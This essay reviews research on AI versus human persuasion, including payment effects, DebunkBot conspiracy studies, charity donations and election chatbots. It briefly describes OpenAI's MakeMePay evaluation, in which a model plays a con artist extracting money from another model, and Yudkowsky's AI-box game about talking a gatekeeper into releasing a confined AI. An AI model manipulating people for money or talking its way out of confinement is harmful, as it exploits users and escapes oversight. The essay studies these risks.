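In experiments with people, the answer depends heavily on what researchers measure. Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, compared payment with a form of argument among 8,286 Swedish adults under 50. They offered one group 200 kronor (about $24) for getting vaccinated within 30 days of becoming eligible, and asked another to write down the arguments that would best convince someone else to get vaccinated. They then used official records to check who got the vaccine.

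| | Effect on intending to get vaccinated | Effect on getting vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Offer of 200 kronor | +3.7 pp | +4.2 pp |
| Writing arguments | +2.7 pp | +1.3 pp (not significant) |

Payment and argument-writing appeared to work about equally well when measured by people's intentions to get vaccinated. But the actual vaccination rate was 3.1 points higher with payment than with argument-writing and two other unpaid approaches taken together (p = 0.038). Writing your own arguments is a milder form of persuasion than talking to someone who answers your objections, and no group was both paid and asked to write arguments. Neither outcome measures whether the payment changed what people believed about the vaccine.

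A payment could lower people's opinion of what they are paid to do. Critics of paying people to get vaccinated argued that it might suggest the vaccine was dangerous. The Swedish payment didn't reduce uptake, but if a chatbot offered people cash to sign a petition, they might well suspect that something was wrong with it.

Money also makes belief harder to measure, because a persuader can pay people to report opinions they don't hold. If a participant gets £5 for moving a slider to 80, the slider no longer measures their opinion. Researchers would have to settle the payment first and then ask for the participant's opinion without paying for the answer, preferably where the persuader can't see it.

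### The Manifold market

In mid-2025, the writer of a newsletter for Manifold, an online prediction market where users bet play money, invited strangers to bet on whether they could persuade him to resolve a question YES. He was responsible for resolving it, which meant declaring the answer and settling the bets. He promised to try very hard to resolve it NO, and he allowed almost any tactic except violence and other crimes. The original suggestion was for an AI to do the persuading, but he wanted a human benchmark.

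A couple of hundred traders took part. Some threatened the writer with bad ratings, but he refused to negotiate. Offers of play money failed because he already had plenty. Others promised cat pictures or threatened to eat large amounts of meat to spite vegans, and one threatened to cut off his own toes. The writer conceded that $10,000 in extra donations to effective charities would be enough, but at the time that seemed far more than anyone would pay.

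The most persistent trader, Tony, posted long messages every day, using AI to write many of them and to find personal details online. He and the writer eventually met at a forecasting meetup and got on well. The writer later counted Tony's side bet with his son about the market among the most persuasive things he heard. On the last day, several traders pledged large donations, and Tony made a final appeal about what a YES would mean to his family. The writer fell asleep early, woke up to many notifications, and resolved the market YES. The donors kept their promises and gave about $4,000 in all, though the writer guessed that about half of it might have gone to charity anyway.

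This experiment had one subject and human persuaders, with no control group and no AI condition. We can't tell how much of the result came from the money, from Tony, or from the writer's guilt about disappointing people. He was also somewhat open to persuasion, since he had privately given himself about a 20% chance of giving in and thought the experiment would be pointless if nothing could persuade him. The money went to charities, but he cared about them, so it could still work as a side payment.

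The market's outcome also depended only on what he chose to do, so the traders had no separate belief to change.

### Whose persuasion is it?

The writer concluded that AI was not yet superhuman at persuasion. A reader objected that the experiment had no bearing on this, and that Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, could probably have bribed the writer too if someone had given it $10,000. The writer asked whether the persuasion would then come from Opus or from the cash.

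If we want to measure how persuasive a model is, money from the experimenter is an extra resource, and a fair comparison gives the human persuader the same amount. If we are worried about what a model might get someone to do, the source of the money matters much less, because a guard who takes a bribe will open the door whoever supplied the money. The case is harder if the AI earned the money itself, because its ability to pay would be partly its own achievement, but running a profitable business is a different skill from changing people's minds.

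Another solution is to ban payments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-risk writer whose suggestion prompted the Manifold market, did this in his 2002 rules for the "AI-box" experiment, in which one person plays an AI confined to a computer and another plays the gatekeeper who can release it. The AI player may promise imaginary riches within the story but can't offer the gatekeeper a real $100. The only real money on offer was the $10 in the first test and $20 in the second that the gatekeeper would earn for keeping the AI confined. An AI player under these rules can win only with words, though Yudkowsky calls the results strictly anecdotal. The rules suit a test of argument alone, but a real AI with access to a bank account wouldn't have to follow them.

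The Manifold writer also argued that bribes matter less than they seem to, because rivals can match them. He called persuasion "thermostatic" because the harder one side pushed him, the harder the other pushed back. The same critic replied that peer pressure works the opposite way, since each person who urges you to drink encourages others to join in, and that most advertising provokes no reaction.

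To match an offer, rivals also have to know about it. Traders on Manifold could read each other's comments and respond. In a private conversation with an AI, nobody else would know about the bribe. Even when rivals know, they have to care enough about the outcome to pay.

### Separating the money from the AI

Whether the persuading was the AI's or the cash's is something an experiment could answer. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to a human or an AI persuader, and randomly decide whether the persuader can offer £5 for signing a petition. These compliance rates are invented:

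| | No payment | £5 for signing | Effect of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 30% | 50% | +20 pp |
| AI persuader | 40% | 70% | +30 pp |
| Effect of using the AI | +10 pp | +20 pp | |

Without money, the AI gets 10 points more compliance than the human. The payment adds 20 points when a human offers it. If these effects simply added up, the AI with money would reach 60% (30 + 10 + 20). It reaches 70%, so combining them is worth another 10 points:

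extra effect of combining = (70 − 40) − (50 − 30) = 10

Perhaps the AI explains the offer more clearly, or its arguments give people a respectable reason to take the money.

An experiment that compared only two of these groups, an AI that can pay and a human who can't, would find a 40-point difference. It would be easy to report this as the AI's persuasive advantage, but the AI is only 10 points ahead when neither can pay. Giving Opus $10,000 and watching it succeed would have the same problem unless we also saw what a person could do with that money.

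Now suppose the researchers also measure agreement with the petition, and find that the AI raises it by 11 points and the human by 5, whether or not they can pay. The money would then have bought signatures without increasing agreement. Reporting only signatures would make the bribe look very persuasive, while reporting only agreement would hide its effect on signatures.

The extra effect of combining is the hardest to estimate because the estimate is subject to the errors in all four groups. With the percentages above, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point extra effect would require about 700 people per group, and a 5-point effect would require nearly 2,900 per group. The combination might also appear to add little because the AI already persuades most people without paying them, which leaves little room for a gain, as in the Project Debater vote.

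Researchers would also have to decide who controls the money. If software shows everyone the same £5 offer, the experiment tests the effect of the offer itself. If each persuader has a budget and decides how to spend it, the experiment also tests how well they bargain, including how well they judge who needs paying and how little each person will accept. An AI could bargain very well even if its arguments were ordinary.

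In either version, people have to believe they will be paid. Campos-Mercade and colleagues warn that the effect of a payment may depend on who offers it and whether people trust them. If people trust a chatbot's promise less than a person's, the first experiments could underestimate how persuasive an AI with a record of paying would be.

### What does it cost to persuade someone?

The Manifold writer suggested judging an AI by how much persuasion it achieves per dollar. If an AI could get the same result from him with $30 of computing and a trinket in the post, he would take that as some evidence of superhuman ability. Another reader thought only scale and cost mattered. He argued that anyone who relies on bribes runs out of money, while a super-persuasive AI should win over a substantial share of people for less than $100 in computing costs, though he gave no evidence for that figure.

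To calculate the cost fairly, we divide the extra spending by the number of people who comply only because of the money. In the invented example, for every 100 people who talk to the AI that can offer money, 70 sign and collect £5 each, or £350 in total. But 40 of them would have signed anyway, so each of the 30 extra signatures costs £11.67.

When most people would comply without payment, most of the money goes to people who would have complied anyway. In the Swedish trial, 71.6% of the control group got vaccinated, compared with about 76% of those offered money. That is roughly four extra vaccinations per 100 people, or about 18 payments ($430) per extra vaccination. The cost to society is lower, because the recipients still have the money. A persuader could save most of the money by paying only the people who would comply only if paid, and a long conversation with each person might help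 an AI identify them.

Persuading people by argument also costs money, mainly because somebody has to get them to listen. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of winning over one additional American voter with a chatbot. They divided the cost per conversation by 0.05, assuming that each conversation would raise support by 5 percentage points, the effect they found five weeks after conversations about immigration policy in their experiment.

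| How people came to chat | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, offering $1 for a chat | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Computing accounted for only about $0.05 of the cost of each conversation. People received the $1 for chatting whether or not they agreed in the end, so it was not a bribe. The offer seems to have made recruitment cheaper, but the researchers ran the two ad campaigns one after the other rather than assigning the offer at random, and the campaigns produced only 55 and 102 conversations. The calculation also assumes that people who came for the dollar were as easy to persuade as everyone else.

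Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter costs more with video ads, at $100, than with a chatbot. This estimate assumes that ads would be only 1% as effective in real life as in their experiment, while the chatbot would be just as effective. The 1% was the lowest guess from the 12 experts they surveyed. The median guess was 14%, which would bring the cost of ads down to about $7 per voter. Whether the chatbot is cheaper therefore depends almost entirely on an untested assumption.

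Costs per person are comparable only when people do the same thing. A vaccination, a petition signature and a changed survey answer are worth different amounts, so $50 could be expensive for one and cheap for another.

### When the AI asks for money

In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, the AI tries to get money from its audience instead of offering it. One model plays a con artist and another plays the "mark", who is told that it has just received $100 and should use it rationally. In OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the mark was always GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of 1,000 conversations, often by asking for just $2 or $3. OpenAI's deep research model was paid less often but collected more money, 21% of the total available.

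These results depend on how the mark is told to behave. Inspect's *Make Me Pay*, a version that works with models from different developers, has three sets of instructions for the mark. The default instructions describe a cautious mark, the "guarded" ones warn it about deception and order it not to give money away, and the "generous" ones describe a mark that wants to give its money away as soon as possible.

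People may respond differently from GPT-4o. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) put participants in the mark's place, with simulated money and ChatGPT-4o as the con artist. In the control group, which had watched a video on the history of AI, 32.4% paid. Fan and colleagues compare this with the 57% when GPT-4o was the mark, and suggest that tests between models may overestimate how easily AI can manipulate people. But the con artist in that test was GPT-4.5, so the persuader differed as well as the mark. The people who paid gave $60.82 on average, so the control group gave away about 20% of its money in total, close to deep research's 21%. Participants knew they wouldn't lose real money, which could have made them more generous.

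None of these results show whether an AI could bribe people effectively, because the mark loses money by complying, while someone who accepts a bribe gains it. A model that is good at begging for $3 may be bad at choosing what to offer someone who doesn't want to sign a petition. To test bribery, researchers would have to give the $100 to the con artist and let it pay the mark.

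## How does the choice of participants affect the conclusion?

Every comparison between AI and human persuaders involves two groups of participants. The human persuaders set the standard the AI has to beat, and the people being persuaded determine whose views the result describes. Choosing different people for either group can change the conclusion, even with the same model.

In the expert experiments, the AI moved people 2.7 times as far as random laypeople did but only 1.6 times as far as elite debaters did, so a study that compared it only with laypeople would have made it look much more persuasive relative to humans. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among persuadees whose starting agreement was at the 25th percentile (lower than that of three-quarters of the sample) and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. An experiment on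 people who mostly opposed a policy could therefore report more than twice the lead of one on people who mostly supported it.

### Which persuadees widened the AI's lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues divided the persuadees by 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which gave 49 subgroups. The AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of them, with estimates from 3.3 to 9.0 points. It may also have led in the other four, because estimates for small subgroups are too imprecise to rule that out. The 45 significant results aren't independent, because every persuadee belongs to one subgroup for each characteristic, so the analysis uses the same conversations up to 14 times.

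Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the lead differed between kinds of people. After correction for the number of tests, only two of the 14 characteristics made a significant difference: how much the people being persuaded already agreed with the policy, and how much they knew about the issue.

As in the Project Debater vote, people who already agree have less room to move, which may explain part of the first result. If someone starts at 90 on a scale that ends at 100, an AI that would otherwise have moved them by 13 points can move them by only 10, while a human who would have moved them by 7 still can. The AI's lead falls from 6 points to 3, although neither persuader is less convincing. Supporters may also be harder to persuade because they have already heard the best arguments. Comparing people who start at 40 with people who start at 60 would help to separate these explanations,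 because both groups have plenty of room to move.

The lead was 7.0 points among persuadees who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This fits the idea that the AI persuades people by supplying information, since less of it is new to well-informed people. The difference is fairly small, though, and the sample probably included few real experts on pensions or protest law, so extending the trend to them would be guesswork.

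Many persuadees took part more than once. The first three experiments included 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, an average of about four each. Those who returned may have been the ones who enjoyed arguing online, and they may also have learned to recognise the AI's style. Software assigned partners separately for each conversation, so returning persuadees didn't give the AI an unfair advantage, but its lead with them could differ from its lead with newcomers. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the AI also led in persuadees' first sessions. In the fourth experiment, on donations, each person could take part only once, and the AI still did better than the canvassers.

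### Does it matter that persuadees are paid volunteers?

Persuadees in the expert experiments earned about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an engagement check marked by GPT-4. Paying people to read attentively probably helps the AI more than it helps humans, because the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, while coached debaters wrote fewer than 300. Someone scrolling on a phone might read everything a debater wrote but give up on the AI after a paragraph. However, pay can't explain why the AI did better among these persuadees, since they earned the same rate whoever they talked to.

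The persuadees also chose to take part. They are probably more willing than most people to discuss politics with a stranger, which may make every persuader more effective. The effect on the AI's lead is harder to predict. People who dislike chatbots may avoid online studies, which would inflate the lead, but regular survey-takers may have seen so much AI writing that it bores them, which would shrink it. Researchers assign partners after people volunteer, so self-selection can't create a lead among those who took part, but the lead could be smaller or larger among everyone else.

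Participants who answer the same questions before and after someone argues for a policy can easily guess what the researchers are studying. Some may raise their rating to be helpful. This would inflate the measured effect of both AI and human persuaders, so it could explain the AI's lead only if people were more eager to please after talking to the AI, which could happen if the AI made its position clearer. Eagerness to please is a poor explanation for the quiz results, because going along with a false answer reduced people's chance of a bonus.

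Persuadees may also recognise the AI. In the incentivised quiz, Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner could be a person or an AI. About 91% of those with a model thought that it was an AI, but so did 51% of those with a human. This could bias the comparison in either direction, because people might trust an AI's general knowledge or might discount its arguments. Suppose that believing a partner is an AI changes compliance by the same amount whether or not the belief is true. Its contribution to the AI's lead is then:

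bias = (0.91 − 0.51) × effect of the belief = 0.4 × effect of the belief

To explain all of Claude's 7.6-point lead, the belief would have to raise compliance by 19 points (7.6 ÷ 0.4). Other experiments make such a large effect seem unlikely. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* describes a 2025 study of DebunkBot, a chatbot that tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The chatbot worked whether the researchers introduced it as an AI or as a human. This doesn't rule out a smaller bias in the quiz, where a reputation for knowing facts would be unusually helpful.

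We don't know how many persuadees recognised the AI in the expert experiments. The researchers didn't ask, because most persuadees had several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones.

### Do only weakly held views change?

Most people have probably given little thought to the state pension age, so an AI might be shifting opinions they barely held. In the expert experiments, 48% of persuadees who initially opposed the policy ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. This doesn't necessarily show that the AI changed firm views, because an opponent could become a supporter by moving only from 45 to 55.

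Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because some people believe them with great confidence. The original 2024 DebunkBot experiment involved 2,190 American adults who said they believed at least one, according to Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind*. Some of the theories were decades old, such as those about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Participants' belief fell by an average of 20% after they talked with the chatbot, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where some of the researchers work.

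Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried the same approach within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and again within days of the assassination of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, in September 2025. American adults recruited online described their view of the attack in their own words. A model summarised that view, and the participants rated their confidence in the summary from 0 to 100.

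Software then assigned half of them to a conversation with Google's Gemini, which had instructions to use evidence to talk them out of the conspiracy theory. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the attack. The rest, the active control group, debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

| | Trump attack | Kirk attack |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with conspiracy beliefs | 472 | 1,042 |
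| Fall in belief, compared with the pets conversation | 6.95 points | 7.48 points |
| Fall in belief, compared with the list of facts | 5.60 points | 6.48 points |

All four differences were statistically significant. Subtracting the last row from the one above suggests that the list of facts lowered belief by only about a point. The researchers also found no reliable difference between political parties. They doubt that people were just trying to please them, because earlier tests found little of this in anonymous online experiments. (In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, seven of them with people who held conspiracy beliefs, the bot wrongly claimed that nobody had murdered him. The researchers kept these in the main analysis.)

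In the Kirk experiment, the conversation had more effect on confident believers, whereas it should have had less if only weakly held beliefs changed. Each extra point of initial belief went with an extra fall of 0.155 points, so someone who started at 80 fell about 6 points further than someone who started at 40. Some of this may be another effect of the scale, since a person who starts at 80 has more room to fall. In the Trump experiment, initial belief made no significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to be much help. Its interval was wide enough to include the person at 80 falling 8 or 9 points less than the person at 40.

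Not all of the 1,514 participants were convinced of a conspiracy. GPT-4o sorted their written answers into "yes", "maybe" and "no", and the researchers kept the "yes" and "maybe" groups. In the Trump experiment, the "maybe" group gave the claim of a cover-up or conspiracy an average of 48.5 out of 100, which is close to undecided, while the "yes" group averaged 72.5.

People can also be confident in a theory they heard recently without being attached to it through years of defending it to friends, and Costello and colleagues suggest that these new beliefs had not yet "hardened". The original experiment partly addresses this concern, because the AI also changed views on theories that had circulated for decades. Together, the experiments make it unlikely that only weakly held views change. A stronger test would recruit people whose friendships or income depend on a theory. None of these experiments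 included human persuaders, so they can't show whether the AI's advantage over people is larger or smaller for firmly held beliefs.

The result can also depend on how researchers account for people who drop out. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit the debunking group, compared with three in the pets group and none in the group that read the facts. Costello and colleagues assumed that the conversation had no effect on anyone who quit. About a month after the Kirk experiment, 872 of the 1,042 people with conspiracy beliefs answered another survey. Those from the debunking group scored 3.3 points lower on belief in other popular conspiracy theories (p = 0.044). When the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of people who were less likely to return, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16).

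### Why did earlier studies find no difference on average?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 comparisons between models and humans, with 17,422 participants. The models were more persuasive by an average of 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). On a 100-point scale, if individual answers have a standard deviation of 23 points, that is less than half a point.

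The individual results varied widely around this average. About 76% of the variation was beyond what chance would produce, so the models probably did better than humans in some settings and worse in others. The researchers looked at three possible reasons: which model the study used, whether people read one message or had a conversation, and whether the topic was health, politics or something else. None of these made a significant difference on its own, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, with models doing better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, and on health than on politics.

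That 82% deserves little confidence, because the researchers estimated five separate effects from only 12 results. They acknowledge that a statistical model can fit random quirks very well with so little data. Their model also estimated that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than the GPT-4 models after accounting for the other factors, which is more likely due to the shortage of data than to a real decline.

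The analysis also didn't account for how skilled or motivated the human persuaders were. They included quiz players competing for £10 and, according to Liu and colleagues, a public health authority with messages about vaccines. Averaging across these groups tells us little about whether a model can beat either one.

The average is a reasonable summary of how older models, mostly writing single messages, compared with a mixture of humans. The search for studies ended in May 2025, five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested single messages. The average is therefore consistent with the later result in which language models beat debaters and canvassers.

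### Other countries, and people who would refuse

The participants in all seven studies came from paid online panels, mostly in the United States. Those in the expert experiments were fluent English speakers who answered questions about British policies. We therefore know much less about persuasion in other languages and countries.

In the Hebrew-language experiment by Havin and Kleinman, participants came from online public groups in Israel and knew in advance whether their partner was a person or a bot. After a live chat, they changed 23.6% of their answers if they had talked to a person and 19.2% if they had talked to GPT-4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment differed from the British ones in more than language, so this result doesn't show that AI has no advantage in Hebrew. GPT-4 was an older model, and a second model shortened its messages and matched them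 to the user's style, which probably removed much of the advantage of length. The human partners were other participants, who were asked to discuss all five topics but weren't asked to change anyone's mind.

Researchers could isolate the effect of language by randomly assigning bilingual people to have the same kind of conversation in Hebrew or English. The human persuaders would have to be equally fluent in both. A difference between countries would be harder to interpret, because people in different countries also disagree about different things and have different experience of AI.

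All of these experiments leave out people who would refuse to talk with a language model. A commentator told Semafor in 2024 that conspiracy-minded people might not choose to talk to a debunking bot, and that the bot could inspire conspiracy theories itself. But some people refuse because they are busy, and they may be no harder to persuade than anyone else.

Researchers could study some of these people by randomly varying how much they offer for taking part. Suppose that 20% of people accept £3 and the AI moves them 13 points on average, while 50% accept £30 and it moves them 10 points. The second group contains the people who would have come for £3, plus another 30% who needed the larger payment. If the payment doesn't affect how people respond to the arguments, the AI's impact on those reluctant people is:

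impact on reluctant people = (0.50 × 10 − 0.20 × 13) ÷ 0.30 = 8 points

In this invented example, the AI still persuades reluctant people, but about 40% less than it does the usual volunteers. Assigning some people at each payment level to a human persuader would show whether the AI's lead over humans also shrinks. The study would still miss people who refuse even £30, and they may well be the hardest to persuade.

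## Do the effects last and change what people do?

Most of the AI's effect on people's opinions faded within months, although a small part was still measurable. The AI also got people to give more to charity right after a conversation, but its effect on a new donation decision months later was too small to detect. Outside experiments, very few people reply to chatbots, which limits how many people they can persuade.

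### What was left after five to ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the persuadees from the expert experiments to a follow-up survey. Of the 4,055 people in the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 (69%) rated the policies again. About ten months had passed since the conversations with laypeople and debaters, and about five since those with canvassers.

| | Right after the conversation | 5–10 months later (95% interval) | Share left |
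|---|---|---|---|
| AI's persuasive impact | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders' impact | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

The AI's impact and its lead over humans were both still statistically significant. The human persuaders' impact wasn't, but some of it may have remained. If it had faded at the same rate as the AI's, about 1 point would be left (14% of 7.3), which is well inside the interval. The AI may therefore have kept its lead because it moved people further to begin with, rather than because its arguments were more memorable.

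The follow-up found no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, though there was a reason to expect it. The AI's long, rapid messages gave people less chance to think of objections, and opinions that change without much thought tend to change back.

The result also makes it less likely that persuadees were only being polite, because someone who moved a slider in November to please a researcher would have little reason to do so again the following September. But this applies only to the 1.9 points that remained. The other 11 points could have disappeared because they reflected politeness in the first place, because people forgot, or because they had since heard the other side, and the follow-up can't separate these explanations.

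Opinions probably drifted back quickly at first and then more slowly. In the 2025 political study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect shrank by the same proportion every month, less than 1% would be left after five months (0.39⁵ ≈ 0.009). In the later follow-up, 14% remained, and even the bottom of the interval was about 3%. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest.

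About three in ten people didn't return, which could bias the results in either direction. Return rates were similar in the AI and human groups, and the AI's lead survived two checks: giving more weight to the kinds of people who were less likely to return, and making pessimistic assumptions about those who were missing. We can also ask what the missing people would have to be like for the AI's lead to be zero across everyone:

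lead among missing people = −(0.69 × 1.5) ÷ 0.31 = −3.3 points

Humans would need to have been 3.3 points more persuasive than the AI among the people who didn't return. That seems unlikely, because the AI led in almost every subgroup immediately after the conversation. A less extreme possibility is that the missing people had lost interest and kept none of the change, which would make the AI's remaining impact across everyone about 1.3 points (0.69 × 1.9).

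The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments, which left them less freedom to pick a favorable analysis. Still, the interval for the AI's own impact starts at only 0.4 points, so I would want another study to replicate the result before relying on it.

### Giving away part of a £1 bonus

In the fourth expert experiment, persuadees talked with a persuader and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments, or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm.

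The researchers chose Save the Children to suit the canvassers. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £37 per donor. The canvassers' pay and prizes were the same as before. The researchers instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. The median conversation lasted five turns and ten minutes.

| | People | Extra donation compared with control (95% interval) |
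|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3p (16.6p to 26.0p) |
| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6p (1.5p to 11.6p) |
| Claude's lead | | 14.7p (11.3p to 18.1p) |

The bonus was £1, so each percentage point of it is worth a penny. The paper's summary describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers (21.3 ÷ 6.6 = 3.2). This ratio is much less certain than the 14.7p lead, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. With the same 14.7p lead, the ratio would be about 11 if the canvassers' effect were 1.5p and a little over 2 if it were 11.6p.

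Most of Claude's 14.7p lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with Claude. Even if all those extra donors had given the full £1, they would account for only 6p of the lead.

It is less clear what Claude did better than the canvassers. Persuadees rated their partner on seven persuasive techniques, and Claude scored higher on all of them. The largest difference was in helping people make a concrete plan to give, followed by leading them from small commitments to larger ones. Explaining the impact of a donation, the technique in Claude's instructions, came third. People who had just given money may have rated the whole conversation more highly, so these ratings are weak evidence about which technique worked. The experiment also didn't test Claude at human writing speed, so we don't know whether its lead over the canvassers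 would have disappeared, as its lead over debaters did.

The sums were tiny. At £140 an hour, a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in canvasser pay and raised an extra 6.6p. Persuadees earned about £2 for the same ten minutes, so the £1 bonus was a noticeable addition to their pay. But giving away part of an unexpected bonus is much easier than setting up a monthly payment from your own bank account. The experiment shows that the AI can affect a real choice about money, but gives little evidence of how much it could raise from people giving their own money.

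About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. Claude's lead had fallen from 14.7p to 1.4p (interval −2.2p to 5.0p). Persuasion that wears off within weeks can still matter if the person acts on it first, for example by donating to a charity or voting the next day.

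### Does changing minds get people to act?

The best way to change someone's opinion may not be the best way to get them to act. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models talk to 14,779 UK adults, each about one of several real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The conversations, which took seven minutes on average, raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

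Other actions changed less. In the first experiment, people who had talked to a persuasive AI gave an extra 4.9% of their bonus, about 8p on average, to the organisation behind the petition. Participants could also raise money for it by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and the persuasive AI group clicked only about two more times than the control group. That difference was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

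In the first experiment, effects on support and effects on signing were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05). The correlation was also weak (r = 0.18) in the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies.

These correlations don't rule out a link between attitudes and actions. The first is based on only 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. The second is based on eight strategies, and its interval runs from about −0.60 to 0.79. All eight strategies also raised signing by fairly similar amounts, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Because the comparison is between strategies, it can't show whether individuals who changed their minds became more likely to sign.

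The results for factual information are more convincing, because the researchers randomly assigned the AI's instructions. In the first experiment, telling the AI to provide facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it made almost no difference to signing (12 points compared with 13). In the second, the same approach was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures:

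| Instruction to the AI | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| Choose freely from all the strategies | 23.7 pp |
| Help the person make a specific plan | 21.2 pp |
| Build up from small commitments | 20.6 pp |
| Provide facts about the issue | 16.2 pp |

A supporter of the cause may already know the facts and just need a reason to sign now. An opponent may find the facts interesting and become less hostile, but still not want to give a campaign group their email address.

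The AI beat debaters at changing opinions while using the information strategy, but we can't assume that it would beat them by as much at getting people to act. The donation experiment tested this directly against canvassers and found a larger relative advantage for the AI, though it tested only one charity and gave the AI different instructions.

### Experiments during three elections

Voting is the action people worry about most, but experiments have measured only what people say they will do. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, David Rand and colleagues randomly assigned people to chat with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

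The American experiment had 2,306 participants. An AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effect in the other direction was smaller, but sources disagree on its size. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, gives 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Waldron (2026) gives 1.51 points in a Cornell University article, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*.

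The effects were much larger in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), at about 10 points among opposition voters in both countries. One possible reason is that by late 2024 most Americans had heard about Trump for years and had little left to learn. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports an even larger shift on a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelics, in a test with 500 people. This fits the finding from the expert experiments that the AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about an issue. The timing also differed, as the Canadians took part in the week before their election and the Americans about two months before theirs.

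Facts mattered here as well. Stopping the AI from using them cut its effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

Rand told the news agency AFP that about one in ten Canadian and Polish respondents, and about one in 25 Americans, switched their voting intention when asked how they would vote that day (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). He added that people's stated intentions are not the same as their actual votes. About a third of the American effect remained after a month, so a shift of 3.9 points would have shrunk to about 1.3.

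The American effect was roughly four times as large as the effects of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. Rand called it "not a huge effect", which seems right, because political ads have little effect themselves. Ads also reach people who never agreed to watch them. If a conversation is four times as effective as an ad, a campaign has to get at least a quarter as many people to talk to its chatbot as see its ads to have the same total effect.

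### How many people reply?

In the 2026 midterm elections, some American campaigns sent voters text messages and had an AI answer anyone who replied. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) had a conversation with the AI, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a Democratic firm that runs such chatbots, told CBS that 10% to 20% of people who reply keep chatting for at least an hour.

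Those figures come from different sources, but together they give a rough idea of what a campaign could expect from texting a million people:

conversations = 1,000,000 × 1.7% = 17,000

conversations of an hour or more = 17,000 × 10% to 20% = 1,700 to 3,400

Other reports suggest that 1.7% may be on the high side:

| Sender | Texts or recipients | Conversations or replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
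| Parsi's campaign | 23,000 texts | about 400 | 1.7% |
| Vector Political, by July 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Vector Political, later in the campaign | over 3 million texts | over 35,000 | about 1.2% |
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | over 1.1 million people | over 10,000 | about 0.9% |

The July figures are from KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). The figures for Defend Our Courts, which supported a candidate for the state's Supreme Court, are from Wisconsin Public Radio. Santalucia also told KERA that 5% to 10% of people respond, which seems inconsistent with his totals unless his firm texts each person several times.

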